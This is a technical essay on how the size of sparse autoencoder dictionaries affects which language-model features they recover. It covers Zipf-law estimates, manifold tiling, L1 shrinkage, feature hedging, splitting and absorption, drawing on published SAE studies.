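Zipf's law sets the exponent relating frequency to rank at −1, which determines only the ratios between frequencies. For example, Templeton and colleagues remark that the millionth feature should represent a concept ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. To find the rank at which frequency falls to one in a billion, we also need to know the average number of features present per token.

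Call that number S, and suppose there are N features in all, with the nth having frequency C/n. The frequencies must add up to S, so C is S divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is close to ln N + 0.58. Setting the last frequency, C/N, to one in a billion gives

$$N(\ln N+0.58)=S\times10^{9}$$

| Features per token, S | Latents needed, N | Constant, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 million | 0.05 |
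| 21 | 1 billion | 1 |
| 300 | 13 billion | 12.6 |

An S of 1 would suit a dictionary of words, because each token belongs to one word. An S of 300 would apply if every active latent in the Sonnet SAEs represented a separate feature. The law's results for these two values differ by a factor of more than 200.

The last row needs a correction because a C of 12.6 would give each of the twelve most common features a frequency above 1, which is impossible. Capping those frequencies at 1 raises the answer to about 14 billion. Word frequencies flatten similarly among the most common words. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites a fit for written English in which the nth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/(n + 2.7).

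That paper also has evidence that the Zipf shape suits SAEs. Its method fixes in advance how many tokens each latent may fire on. Setting these numbers by Zipf's law preserved more of the language model's predictive performance than giving every latent the same number, by over 10% on the paper's measure. The paper suggests that features may follow the law for the same reason words do, but leaves the mechanism to future work.

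The constant C, which sets the level of the curve, has to be measured, and Anthropic's experiment provides a value. The threshold was slightly below 1/N at every dictionary size, so C is slightly below 1. With C equal to 1, the billionth feature has a frequency of one in a billion, which matches Anthropic's rule. But a curve with C = 1 and 12 million features adds up to only about 17 features per token, while the Sonnet SAEs had up to 300 active latents. The totals differ because Anthropic counted mentions of names, and latents also fire on many other things.

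### How often latents fire

The average alive latent in the largest Sonnet SAE fires at most once in 40,000 tokens, as calculated earlier, while the threshold concept appears once in 12 million tokens, up to 300 times less often. The ratio between the two rates is L0 whatever the dictionary's size N, because the average firing rate is L0/N and the threshold is 1/N.

Part of the gap arises because a few very active latents pull up the average. This can't explain all of it if firing rates follow Zipf's law. If the rates fell as 1/n and added up to 300 per token, even the least active of the 12 million latents would fire once in about 680,000 tokens. The steeper fall that Peter and Søgaard saw among rare latents would narrow the gap further.

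The rest probably comes from latents firing on tokens other than the country's name. Templeton and colleagues report that many of their country latents are active on descriptions of a country as well as on its name. A passage that names Rwanda once could therefore activate the Rwanda latent on many tokens. In the allocation model, p is the share of tokens on which the feature is present, so a count of names only approximates p.

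If every concept's feature were present on the same number of tokens per mention, such as twenty, concepts would rank in the same order by tokens as by mentions, and Anthropic's rule would still hold for mentions. If the ratio varies between concepts, some rarely mentioned concepts will get latents early and some often mentioned ones will get them late. This may be one reason the measured curve rises gradually in an S shape. The allocation model alone predicts a sudden jump at the threshold, with a latent for every feature above it and none for any feature below it.

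Low firing rates alone don't show that a wide dictionary has found rare features, because the average rate, L0/N, must fall as the dictionary grows if L0 stays fixed, even if the added latents represent nothing new. He et al. allow 50 active latents per token in their SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, so the average latent must fire once in 655 tokens in a dictionary of 32,768 and once in 2,621 tokens in a dictionary of 131,072. They find that firing rates shift downwards in the wider SAEs, as they expected.

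### Features that can absorb many latents

So far, each feature has had one latent, because one is enough to rebuild a feature that is a single direction. But some features seem to have several dimensions. For example, a model may represent the days of the week as points around a circle, with Wednesday next to Thursday. Researchers call such a structure a feature manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved structures for days, colours, temperatures and ages in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved the model's state along one of these structures, for instance from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

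An SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering a manifold with more and more specialised latents, which is known as tiling. Suppose four latents point north, east, south and west on a circle of radius 1. Reconstructing a point due north takes an activation of 1 from one latent. A point to the north-east takes about 0.71 from each of two latents, for a total of 1.41, so its L1 penalty is 41% higher. With eight evenly spaced latents, the penalty for the worst-placed point is 8% above the minimum, and with 24 it is about 1% above. The reconstruction can be perfect in all three cases, so the extra latents only reduce the penalty.

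These small gains can still reduce the loss more than learning a rare feature would. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the circle is present on 1% of tokens. Increasing the circle's latents from four to eight then reduces the loss as much, per added latent, as learning a feature found once in about 16,500 tokens. Going from eight to 24 is equivalent, per added latent, to learning a feature found once in about 290,000 tokens. The gains shrink quickly, so even if the alternative is a feature found once in 12 million tokens, the circle stops gaining latents at about 44. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle, the SAEs likewise used dozens of latents on it before the loss levelled off.

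A single circle would barely affect a dictionary with millions of latents, but manifolds with more dimensions can take up many more latents. On the higher-dimensional hollow spheres that Michaud and colleagues tested, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

### When latents gather on common features

To see what this does to rare features, Michaud and colleagues adapted a model of how neural networks divide their capacity. The frequency of the ith feature falls as i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a feature with nᵢ latents falls as nᵢ^(−β). A large α means that rare features are much rarer than common ones. A small β means that each added latent brings only a small improvement, but the improvements continue for a long time. The best allocation makes the last latent on every feature save the same amount, which gives

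$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

When α is less than β, the shares fall slowly down the list, and the number of features with at least one latent, D, grows in proportion to N. When β is less than α, the shares fall so fast that the most common features take most of the dictionary, and

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large captures only five times as many features.

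A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents and leave rare features unfound. Michaud and colleagues simulated a list of features in which only the most frequent could use more than one latent, with α = 0.5 and a much smaller β. About 97 million of the 100 million latents went to that feature, so the dictionary found only 3 million features. The rarest of these was nearly 200 times more common than the rarest would have been if every latent had found a new feature.

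In *Position* (2025), SAEs trained on artificial data also concentrated their latents on common inputs. The data came in clusters, and the nth most common cluster had a frequency proportional to n^(−2). The number of latents per cluster rose more than proportionally with the cluster's frequency, and the SAEs represented the vast majority of clusters poorly.

The model implies that a billion latents are enough to learn a one-in-a-billion feature, even if latents gather in this way. At the best allocation, one more latent reduces the loss by the same amount whether it goes to a manifold or to the next rare feature. The slope of the loss curve is therefore proportional to the threshold frequency, which is the frequency of the rarest feature learned. If the loss falls as N^(−x), the slope and the threshold both fall as N^(−(1+x)). The exponent x is β when latents gather on common features and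 α when they don't. In both cases the threshold falls faster than 1/N, so a dictionary that starts at one in 12 million needs fewer than a billion latents to reach one in a billion. Anthropic measured that starting point on trained SAEs, so it already accounts for any latents those SAEs used for tiling.

Published values of x allow a rough estimate. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted x for every layer of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. Five-sixths of the way through each model, x was within about 0.03 of 0.181, the value OpenAI researchers had found at the same relative depth in GPT-4. If x were 0.181, the dictionary would need about half a billion latents. But these fits describe only reconstruction error, with the number of active latents held at 50, and they come from other models. The exponent x was also lower in the middle layers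 of Gemma 2. Anthropic's SAEs are on a middle layer, and a lower exponent would raise the estimate back towards a billion.

### Whether real dictionaries behave this way

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in the regime where β is less than α, because nobody knows either number. They estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from the Gemma Scope slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. This doesn't fit their own definition of the slope as −(1 + α), which would put α between −0.43 and −0.26. A negative α would mean that latents don't gather on common features. But a shallow slope can't rule out gathering, because tiling itself flattens the slope by dividing one common feature's occurrences among many latents.

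On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, they measured a β of about 0.05, low enough for latents to gather even when α is only modestly positive. But they think it is more realistic for a feature to vary in strength as well as position. When they trained SAEs on points at different distances from the centre, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one pointing each way along it. They think this is probably the strongest argument that manifolds won't cause problems in practice.

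The encoder may be preventing the tiling in that test. A latent fires when a weighted sum of the vector's entries passes a fixed threshold. A threshold low enough to include weak points in one direction also includes strong points well to either side, so the latent can't specialise in a narrow arc. Dorrell shows that an idealised dictionary without such an encoder, given enough latents, will keep dividing the data until every direction from a central point has its own latent. If the encoder is the obstacle, SAEs with more flexible encoders could tile these manifolds.

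If thousands of latents crowded onto a manifold with few dimensions, many of their directions would be nearly parallel. Michaud and colleagues looked for this in Gemma Scope. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a nearly parallel neighbour, but in the one SAE where they examined those neighbours, all were dead. This is evidence against heavy tiling of circles and similar shapes, but weaker evidence about manifolds with many dimensions, where thousands of latents can fit without being nearly parallel.

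The results from *The Geometric Wall* suggest instead that x reflects β, because they link x to geometry, while α depends only on how often features occur. Across the layers of Gemma 2, the curvature of the shape formed by the activation vectors predicted x better than depth in the model did. In tests on 150 artificial manifolds, the number of dimensions largely determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew. The Gemma result is less clear, because feature frequencies could change from layer to layer along with the geometry, and most layers had SAEs of only two sizes.

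Bhalla and colleagues observed tiling directly in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five kinds of SAE and counted how many latents each needed to reconstruct a known manifold. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's dimension. When the manifold represented calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that fired on a particular final digit, and so every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Real SAEs therefore use several latents for one common feature. It is harder to tell whether they use more as the dictionary grows, because Bhalla and colleagues tested expansion factors of only 8x and 16x.

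## What an L1 penalty achieves in a small dictionary

The allocation model predicts which features a small dictionary leaves out. The LessWrong commenter instead argued that a very large dictionary is generally unnecessary because the L1 penalty makes activations sparse at any dictionary size. The commenter is right about sparsity, and a few lines of algebra prove it for a simple 1x dictionary.

### Sparse activations without expansion

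Take a dictionary with as many latents as the activation vector has numbers. Let its directions be perpendicular and of length 1, and let the offset **c** be zero. If xᵢ stands for **d**ᵢ · **x**, the distance the vector extends along direction i, the loss on one token splits into a separate term for each latent:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left[(x_i-f_i)^2+\lambda f_i\right]$$

Each term is smallest where its slope, −2(xᵢ − fᵢ) + λ, equals zero, which is at fᵢ = xᵢ − λ/2. Activations can't be negative, so the best choice is

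$$f_i=\max\left(0,\ x_i-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

An SAE's encoder can compute this exactly, with **w**ᵢ = **d**ᵢ and a bias of −λ/2. A latent stays off unless the vector extends more than λ/2 along its direction, so raising λ switches more latents off. The formula does not require N to be larger than D.

Here is the result for a vector with four entries, (1.5, 0.1, −0.3, 0.6), at two values of λ:

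| Latent | xᵢ | fᵢ when λ = 0.4 | fᵢ when λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Two latents are active at the lower λ and one at the higher. None would be active at a λ of 3 or more. Latent 3 is inactive at every λ because the vector's entry in that direction is negative. A 2x dictionary that also contained the opposite of each direction would cover negative entries, and with λ at zero it could reconstruct any vector perfectly.

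The surviving activations are too small, an effect called shrinkage. The penalty subtracts λ/2 from each, so weaker ones lose a larger share. At λ = 0.4, latent 1 loses 13% of its value and latent 4 loses a third. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by keeping the latents that the penalty selected and recalculating their activations without it. In the example, that would restore the activations to 1.5 and 0.6 and reduce the squared error from 0.18 to 0.10.

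### How λ sets L0 in trained SAEs

The directions in a trained SAE are not perpendicular, but λ has the same effect. Anthropic's April *Circuits Updates* (2024) gave results for SAEs on two small language models. Each SAE had 131,072 latents and the same amount of training. Some were trained on vectors from the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, and others on vectors from an MLP, the part of a layer that contains its neurons. The table gives L0, with the loss recovered in brackets. Loss recovered measures how much of the language model's predictive performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original vector.

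| Source of the vectors | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 82 (96%) | 33 (90%) | 9 (84%) |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 264 (97%) | 70 (93%) | 26 (88%) |
| One-layer model, MLP | 100 (98%) | 39 (96%) | 20 (91%) |

On the residual stream, making λ five times larger reduced L0 by a factor of nine and lowered loss recovered by 12 percentage points. L0 also varied with the source of the vectors, from 33 to 70 at λ = 5. Anthropic described cases where halving the number of latents and doubling the training time reduced L0 by 30% but changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1%.

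These dictionaries are large, so they show the effect of λ at a fixed size, but not what happens at 1x. Researchers have also used the same penalty in the 1x, 2x and 4x dictionaries mentioned earlier. Ahmed and colleagues' 4x dictionary had only about fifty active latents, so a low L0 doesn't require a thousandfold expansion.

### Sparse activations from pure noise

A low L0 is weak evidence that an SAE has found features, because data with no features can also produce one. Suppose every entry of the activation vector is independent random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, which gives the vector the same average squared length as Anthropic's rescaled vectors. With D = 4,096, λ = 5 and the perpendicular 1x dictionary, a latent is active only when its entry exceeds 2.5. This happens about 0.6% of the time, so L0 is about 25.

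That is lower than any of Anthropic's three values at the same λ. But the latents don't represent anything, and the reconstruction explains only about 1% of the variance, compared with at least 65% for the Sonnet SAEs.

Sparsity is therefore different from coverage, as noted earlier, and also from each latent representing one thing. Of these three properties, the derivation establishes only sparsity.

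Choi and colleagues found that a dictionary's quality could fall sharply even when sparsity stayed nearly constant. They built artificial 768-number vectors from a known set of directions, with about 60 present at a time, and scored how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A TopK SAE, which keeps only the K most active latents, had an L0 of 60 throughout. It scored 0.98 with 3,072 true directions and 0.18 with 12,288. Random directions would score about 0.14. A standard SAE with an L1 penalty fell from 0.98 to 0.37 as its L0 rose from 67 to 87.

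The harder tests in that experiment used larger dictionaries, at 16x rather than 4x. A large expansion factor therefore doesn't guarantee meaningful latents either.

### When one latent stands for two features

A unit can respond to unrelated things even when activations are sparse. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and some neurons still had several meanings. They explain this with a single on-off neuron that helps predict the next token when four equally likely features each call for a different one. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the average prediction loss is about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss falls to 0.69, so training pushes the neuron toward two meanings.

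Bricken and colleagues expected SAEs to avoid this problem because they are trained to minimize squared error rather than to predict tokens. But squared error also encourages an SAE to mix features that tend to occur together.

Suppose feature B occurs only with feature A, on half of A's tokens. The two are at right angles and equally strong, and the SAE has one latent to spend on them. Ignoring the penalty and the biases, the latent that minimises squared error points in the direction along which the vectors extend furthest, measured by the average square. If B is present on a share q of A's tokens, that direction lies at an angle θ from A towards B, where

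$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2q}{1-q}$$

With q at one half, θ is about 32 degrees. The tilt makes the reconstruction worse when A occurs alone, but much better when both features are present. The average squared error on A's tokens is 0.19, compared with 0.5 for a latent that points exactly along A, so training favours the mixture. Adding the L1 penalty doesn't reduce the tilt, and at λ = 0.5 the best angle is slightly larger, about 33 degrees.

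Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named this effect hedging and studied it in SAEs with a single latent. The true features were two perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more common one cleanly. When the second feature occurred only with the first, on 20% of the first feature's tokens, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first, close to the 0.24 predicted by the formula above.

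A stronger L1 penalty helped in only one of the arrangements they tried:

| How the second feature occurs | What the single latent learns | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|
| Only with the first | A mixture of both | No |
| More often with the first, but also without it | A mixture, if the penalty is weak | Yes, if it is strong enough and the correlation is low enough |
| Less often with the first than without it | The first feature minus some of the second | No |

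The L1 penalty helps in the middle row because a mixed latent also fires on tokens where only the second feature is present, which increases the penalty. The top row has no such tokens. In the bottom row, subtracting some of the second feature doesn't make the latent fire more often.

When Chanin and colleagues then added a second latent, the SAE recovered both features perfectly in the middle and bottom rows, even with a weak penalty. For features nested as in the top row, a second latent can lead to absorption, the split described earlier for Labradors and other dogs.

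### Hedging in language models

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE, added 64 latents and continued training. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part. They measured how far the old latents moved along the new ones' directions, compared with an identical SAE given the same extra training but no new latents. They also subtracted the movement expected along random directions.

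Tests on Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model whose vectors have 2,304 numbers, covered dictionaries from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was far worse in the narrow ones, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. A dictionary of 4,096 latents is about 1.8 times the vector length, so the 1x dictionary that the commenter had in mind falls in the worst range. Some hedging remained even at 65,536 latents, or 28x.

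In one case, a single latent was added to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent responded to style sheets linked from web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly for linking style sheets. This fits the theory's prediction that a general latent carries part of a more specific feature until that feature gets its own latent. The measurement shows that narrow SAEs mix features, but not how much harder this makes their latents to interpret.

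Rare features on their own cause little mixing in a common feature's latent. If B is present on one in 1,000 of A's tokens, the formula gives a tilt of about 0.06 degrees. The common latent therefore carries almost no information about the rare feature, so mixing doesn't make up for the missing latent.

### Too much sparsity

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE can be too sparse, even when it has a latent for every feature. The commenter treated the sparsity from the penalty as if it had no downside.

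The simplest test had five features, each present on 40% of tokens, so a token had two on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. A second SAE started from the correct answer, but its L0 was limited to 1.8. Training moved it away from that answer, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the feature they tended to occur with.

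A larger test had 50 correlated features, with 11 present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered them all. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but at an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together. An SAE containing the true directions and limited to five active latents had a squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed latents. A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity, a standard way to evaluate SAEs, would therefore choose the SAE with mixed latents over the one with the true directions.

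The damage was also hard to undo. An SAE whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 during training kept many incorrect latents, whereas one whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 recovered the features.

When the SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 features, its latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. A small dictionary should therefore have a lower L0 than a large one. But even at that L0, the SAE's latents mixed in features that had no latent of their own, so tuning L0 could not make up for having too few latents.

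Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, then measured how well classifiers using only a few latents performed on more than 100 tasks. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. They set L0 directly or used a newer kind of penalty and did not test plain L1, but raising λ lowers L0, so a strong L1 penalty could plausibly do the same harm as setting L0 too low.

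Researchers disagree about the best L0. In a later update, Anthropic found that an SAE with an L0 of 100 had dozens of latents that fired on more than a tenth of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable, and took this as a reason to aim for more sparsity. The disagreement may come from the tests, since Anthropic examined individual latents while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured classification performance. The models also differed. Anthropic reports in the same update that OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-2 worked best at an L0 of 64 to 128.

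### What small dictionaries can recover

There is good evidence that small dictionaries can be useful despite the results on mixing. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in every larger SAE. Embeddings of this kind usually have a few thousand numbers, so the 4,000-latent SAEs were probably close to 1x. If their latents were mostly accidental mixtures, fewer should have had matches after a 32-fold increase in dictionary size.

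Peng and colleagues explain the matches with a theorem. If the vectors are sums of a few fixed directions, a small dictionary with suitable sparsity approximately recovers the most prevalent directions, and a larger dictionary adds less prevalent ones. The theorem assumes that any two features sometimes occur apart, though an adjusted version allows for nested features. It also assumes that the number of active latents suits the data, which is consistent with the finding that a badly chosen L0 corrupts the latents.

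So a 1x dictionary can be sparse and still contain many useful latents, as the commenter would expect. The theorem is also consistent with Anthropic's rule, because a small dictionary recovers the prevalent features.

### What replaced the plain L1 penalty

Shrinkage gave researchers a reason to look for alternatives to L1. The three main alternatives all determine which latents are active separately from how active they are.

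TopK SAEs need no penalty, because K limits the active latents directly. BatchTopK, a variant, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so that some tokens can use more latents than others. Gated SAEs use one calculation to decide which latents are active and another to set their activations, and they apply the L1 penalty only to the first. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent. An activation below the threshold becomes zero and one above it keeps its full value:

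$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\tau}(z)=\begin{cases}z & \text{if } z>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

TopK with K = 2 and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 both give activations of 1.5 and 0.6 for the vector (1.5, 0.1, −0.3, 0.6) with the same perpendicular dictionary. They select the same two latents as the L1 penalty did at λ = 0.4, but without shrinking their activations.

Anthropic compared TopK and gated SAEs with its standard L1 version. Both had much lower squared error at a given L0. When researchers scored 100 latents without knowing which SAE each came from, they saw no clear difference in interpretability. The lower error could therefore come mostly from removing shrinkage, with little change to the dictionary.

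The methods did differ in how often individual latents fired, even at almost the same average sparsity. The gated SAE had an L0 of 37 and the L1 SAE had an L0 of 38, but 4,998 latents in the gated SAE fired on more than one token in 1,000, compared with 360 in the L1 SAE. This suggests that the L1 SAE spread more of its activity over rarely firing latents.

The commenter's remark about sparsity also applies to TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and is true by definition for TopK. The limits apply too. Chanin and colleagues found more hedging in BatchTopK SAEs than in L1 SAEs, possibly because an L1 penalty discourages some mixtures of positively correlated features. It is also easy to choose the wrong K. JumpReLU was easier to tune in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial test, where a wide range of penalty strengths gave an L0 close to the correct value.

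None of these methods changes which features get latents first. A TopK SAE still lowers its squared error most by representing common, strong features.

### Disentangling only a few traits

The commenter also argues, more narrowly, that a user who wants certain personality traits need only disentangle the features for those traits. This point doesn't depend on L1, and work on robots supports it for common concepts. Ahmed and colleagues fixed a list of concepts, such as the gripper closing next, before examining any activation vectors, then looked for latents that matched. In OpenVLA, with a 4x dictionary and an L1 penalty, they found latents for fourteen kinds of motion and tested each by holding it at a high value. For twelve of the fourteen, the share of steps on which the robot moved in the expected way rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Their users needed latents for a few dozen useful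 concepts, and a small dictionary contained them. But basic motions recur throughout recordings of robots at work, so the experiment is weak evidence about rare concepts.

Isolating one feature can require latents for others. In the earlier example, a user who cares only about A still needs the SAE to have a latent for B. Without one, the latent for A is tilted 32 degrees from A towards B, so turning it up adds 0.62 units of B for every unit of A. If A were politeness and B were flattery, steering the model to be more polite would also increase its flattery.

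Even so, only a limited number of companions matter. A feature present on 1% of A's tokens tilts A's latent by only about half a degree. If about 300 features are present on a token, as L0 in the Sonnet SAEs might suggest, at most 30,000 features can each be present on 1% or more of A's tokens. That is 2.5 times the dimension of the activation vector if D is 12,000. Rarer companions could still tilt the latent noticeably when combined, and nobody seems to have measured by how much. But the limit of 30,000 suggests that a user could isolate one trait reasonably well with far fewer than a billion latents.

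An SAE trained on general text won't necessarily allocate its latents that way, because training prioritises features that are common in the whole dataset over those that accompany politeness. If the trait itself is rare, it may get no latent, whatever the value of λ. Training on many texts that exhibit the trait, as the commenter advised, would make both the trait and the features that accompany it common.

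## What the added latents represent when a dictionary grows

Enlarging a dictionary helps capture rare concepts only if some of the added latents represent concepts the smaller dictionary lacked. Added latents can also represent finer versions of concepts the smaller dictionary already had, which researchers call feature splitting. The SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet contain examples of both.

### San Francisco and earthquakes

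Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their 1-million-latent SAE, two in the 4-million SAE and eleven in the 34-million SAE. Latents for earthquakes appeared in the 4-million SAE but had no counterpart in the 1-million SAE.

The number of San Francisco latents grew about as fast as the number of alive latents, staying near one per million. If every topic had split at that rate, the larger SAEs would have had no room for earthquakes or for the rarer elements and cities that they did represent. Other topics must have split more slowly, but two hand-picked examples can't show how much more slowly.

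### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues used a test called stitching, in which they added a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same activation vectors and measured the change in squared error. They call the latent novel if the error falls, because it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, they call it a reconstruction latent, because the smaller SAE was already reconstructing the same information and now adds it twice.

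The researchers trained eight SAEs with an L1 penalty on GPT-2, whose activation vectors have 768 numbers. The dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents, or 1 to 128 times the size of the activation vector. They also used two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too much computation, so they classified latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. A latent in the larger SAE counted as novel if its highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma Scope.

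An earlier post by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the counts for the step from 768 to 1,536 latents on GPT-2:

| Best match in the smaller SAE | Latents | Error fell when added | Error rose when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less (novel) | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 879 | 281 | 598 |

The cutoff, which the post describes as somewhat arbitrary, works well for novel latents but less well for the rest, since nearly a third of the latents it classed as restatements also reduced the error. Novel latents make up 43% of the larger SAE here, although the post's summary gives a general figure of about 35%.

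Both percentages are shares of the whole larger dictionary, so they understate how much of the growth was new. If the 879 reconstruction latents cover the same features as the smaller SAE's 768, then only 111 of the 768 added latents represent finer versions of those features, and 657 represent new ones. Even a 35% share would equal 70% of the latents added by a doubling. This is the favourable reading, because some of the smaller SAE's latents may have no counterpart in the larger one, in which case more of the others have split.

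A novel latent does not have to represent something rare. One of the 657 fires on the common phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of 0.35, responds to "suggest", "note" and "report". The smaller SAE, with 768 latents, had none dedicated to "make sure", as the allocation model would predict. Leask and colleagues did not test SAEs as large as Anthropic's, so the share of novel latents in a dictionary of millions is unknown.

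Stitching also shows that splitting can make a dictionary larger than it needs to be for a given reconstruction quality. Bussmann and Leask started with the 768-latent SAE and went through the larger SAEs in order, adding only latents that had no close match in the dictionary so far. After they retrained the directions, this dictionary reconstructed activation vectors better with 40,214 latents than the ordinary SAE did with 98,304.

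The comparison favors the stitched dictionary, which has more latents active at once. A stitched version with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288, and a higher L0 tends to lower the error by itself. Stitching also saves no training, since the component SAEs together have about as many latents as the largest ordinary SAE. But the result suggests that a dictionary could hold the same information in fewer latents if they did not split.

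A commenter on the post observed that an SAE of any one size splits some features too finely and misses others because they are too rare. The largest Sonnet SAE, for example, had eleven latents for San Francisco but none for about 40% of London's boroughs.

### Latents built out of other latents

Some of the reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller SAE. Several latents combining into one can explain this, but one latent dividing into several can't. To test whether latents combine, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It had to rebuild each direction from about four entries in a dictionary of 2,304.

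The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts representing scientists, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries.

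So a larger dictionary can gain an Einstein latent while representing little about Einstein that the smaller one could not. Adding the latent still lowers the sparsity penalty, as it did for New York City in the toy dictionary. Such a latent would count as a found concept on Anthropic's frequency curve, so some of the required billion latents would only represent combinations of others.

It is hard to say how much of what the added latents represent is shorthand. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions it was given. The remaining 45% could be specific to individual latents, such as those for Einstein and Android, or the second SAE may have missed it because it used only four parts per latent.

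He et al. argue, using SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B, that wider dictionaries find new features. They started with a latent that fires on events harmful to humanity, taken from the 8x SAE for one middle layer. They gathered its nearest neighbours in three SAEs, 36 latents in all, of which 24 came from the 32x SAE. One of those 24 responds only to Brexit, while the closest latent in the smaller SAEs responds to historical movements in general.

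They take this as evidence of an entirely new feature. It could equally be a case of splitting, with Brexit as one of the movements the general latent used to cover. Adding the Brexit latent to the 8x SAE and measuring the error would help decide between the two, but they relied instead on the similarity of directions in one cluster they selected.

Splits are clearest when the whole family is known in advance. In a reply under their post, Bussmann and Leask report that a weekday latent in the 768-latent SAE split into latents for individual days, plus a few that cover several days, in the 49,152-latent SAE. The original latent's direction was close to the average of the individual days' directions. Together, the larger SAE's latents cover the circle of weekdays described earlier.

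### When a specific latent takes cases from a general one

Splitting does harm mainly when the general latent doesn't survive alongside its specialised versions, or no longer fires on everything it used to. This often happens because of absorption, the effect described earlier for Labradors and other dogs. Chanin and colleagues named the effect in 2024. *HiPACE* (2026), a study of how absorption affects families of related concepts, gives the standard example from their work, a latent for words starting with S that doesn't fire on particular S-words.

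The L1 penalty is enough to produce this. In a two-dimensional example, the direction (1, 0) stands for "starts with S" and (0, 1) stands for whatever else the model represents about the word "short". The activation vector is (1, 0) for "sun", which has no latent of its own here, and (1, 1) for "short". The table compares two dictionaries, ignoring shrinkage.

| | Direction of the S latent | Direction of the "short" latent | Activations on "sun" | Activations on "short" | Penalty on "short" |
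|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| With absorption | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries rebuild both words perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favors it. In the second, the "short" latent has absorbed the S direction, and the S latent stays off for that word. The encoder can do this by giving the S latent weights of (1, −1) and a bias of zero, so that it outputs 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short".

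A person who labelled the S latent from its strongest examples would still call it "starts with S" and would not notice that it fails to fire on "short". This gap would not exist in a dictionary too small to have a latent for "short". Each extra latent for a particular word can create another gap in the general one, and Chanin and colleagues found that absorption gets worse as dictionaries widen.

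As a rough calculation, suppose a text uses 1,000 different S-words with frequencies that follow Zipf's law. If the ten most common words get their own latents, and each of these latents absorbs the S direction completely, the S latent fails to fire on 39% of S-words in running text. With a hundred such latents, it fails to fire on 69%. Real absorption is less regular, so these figures are upper limits for the example.

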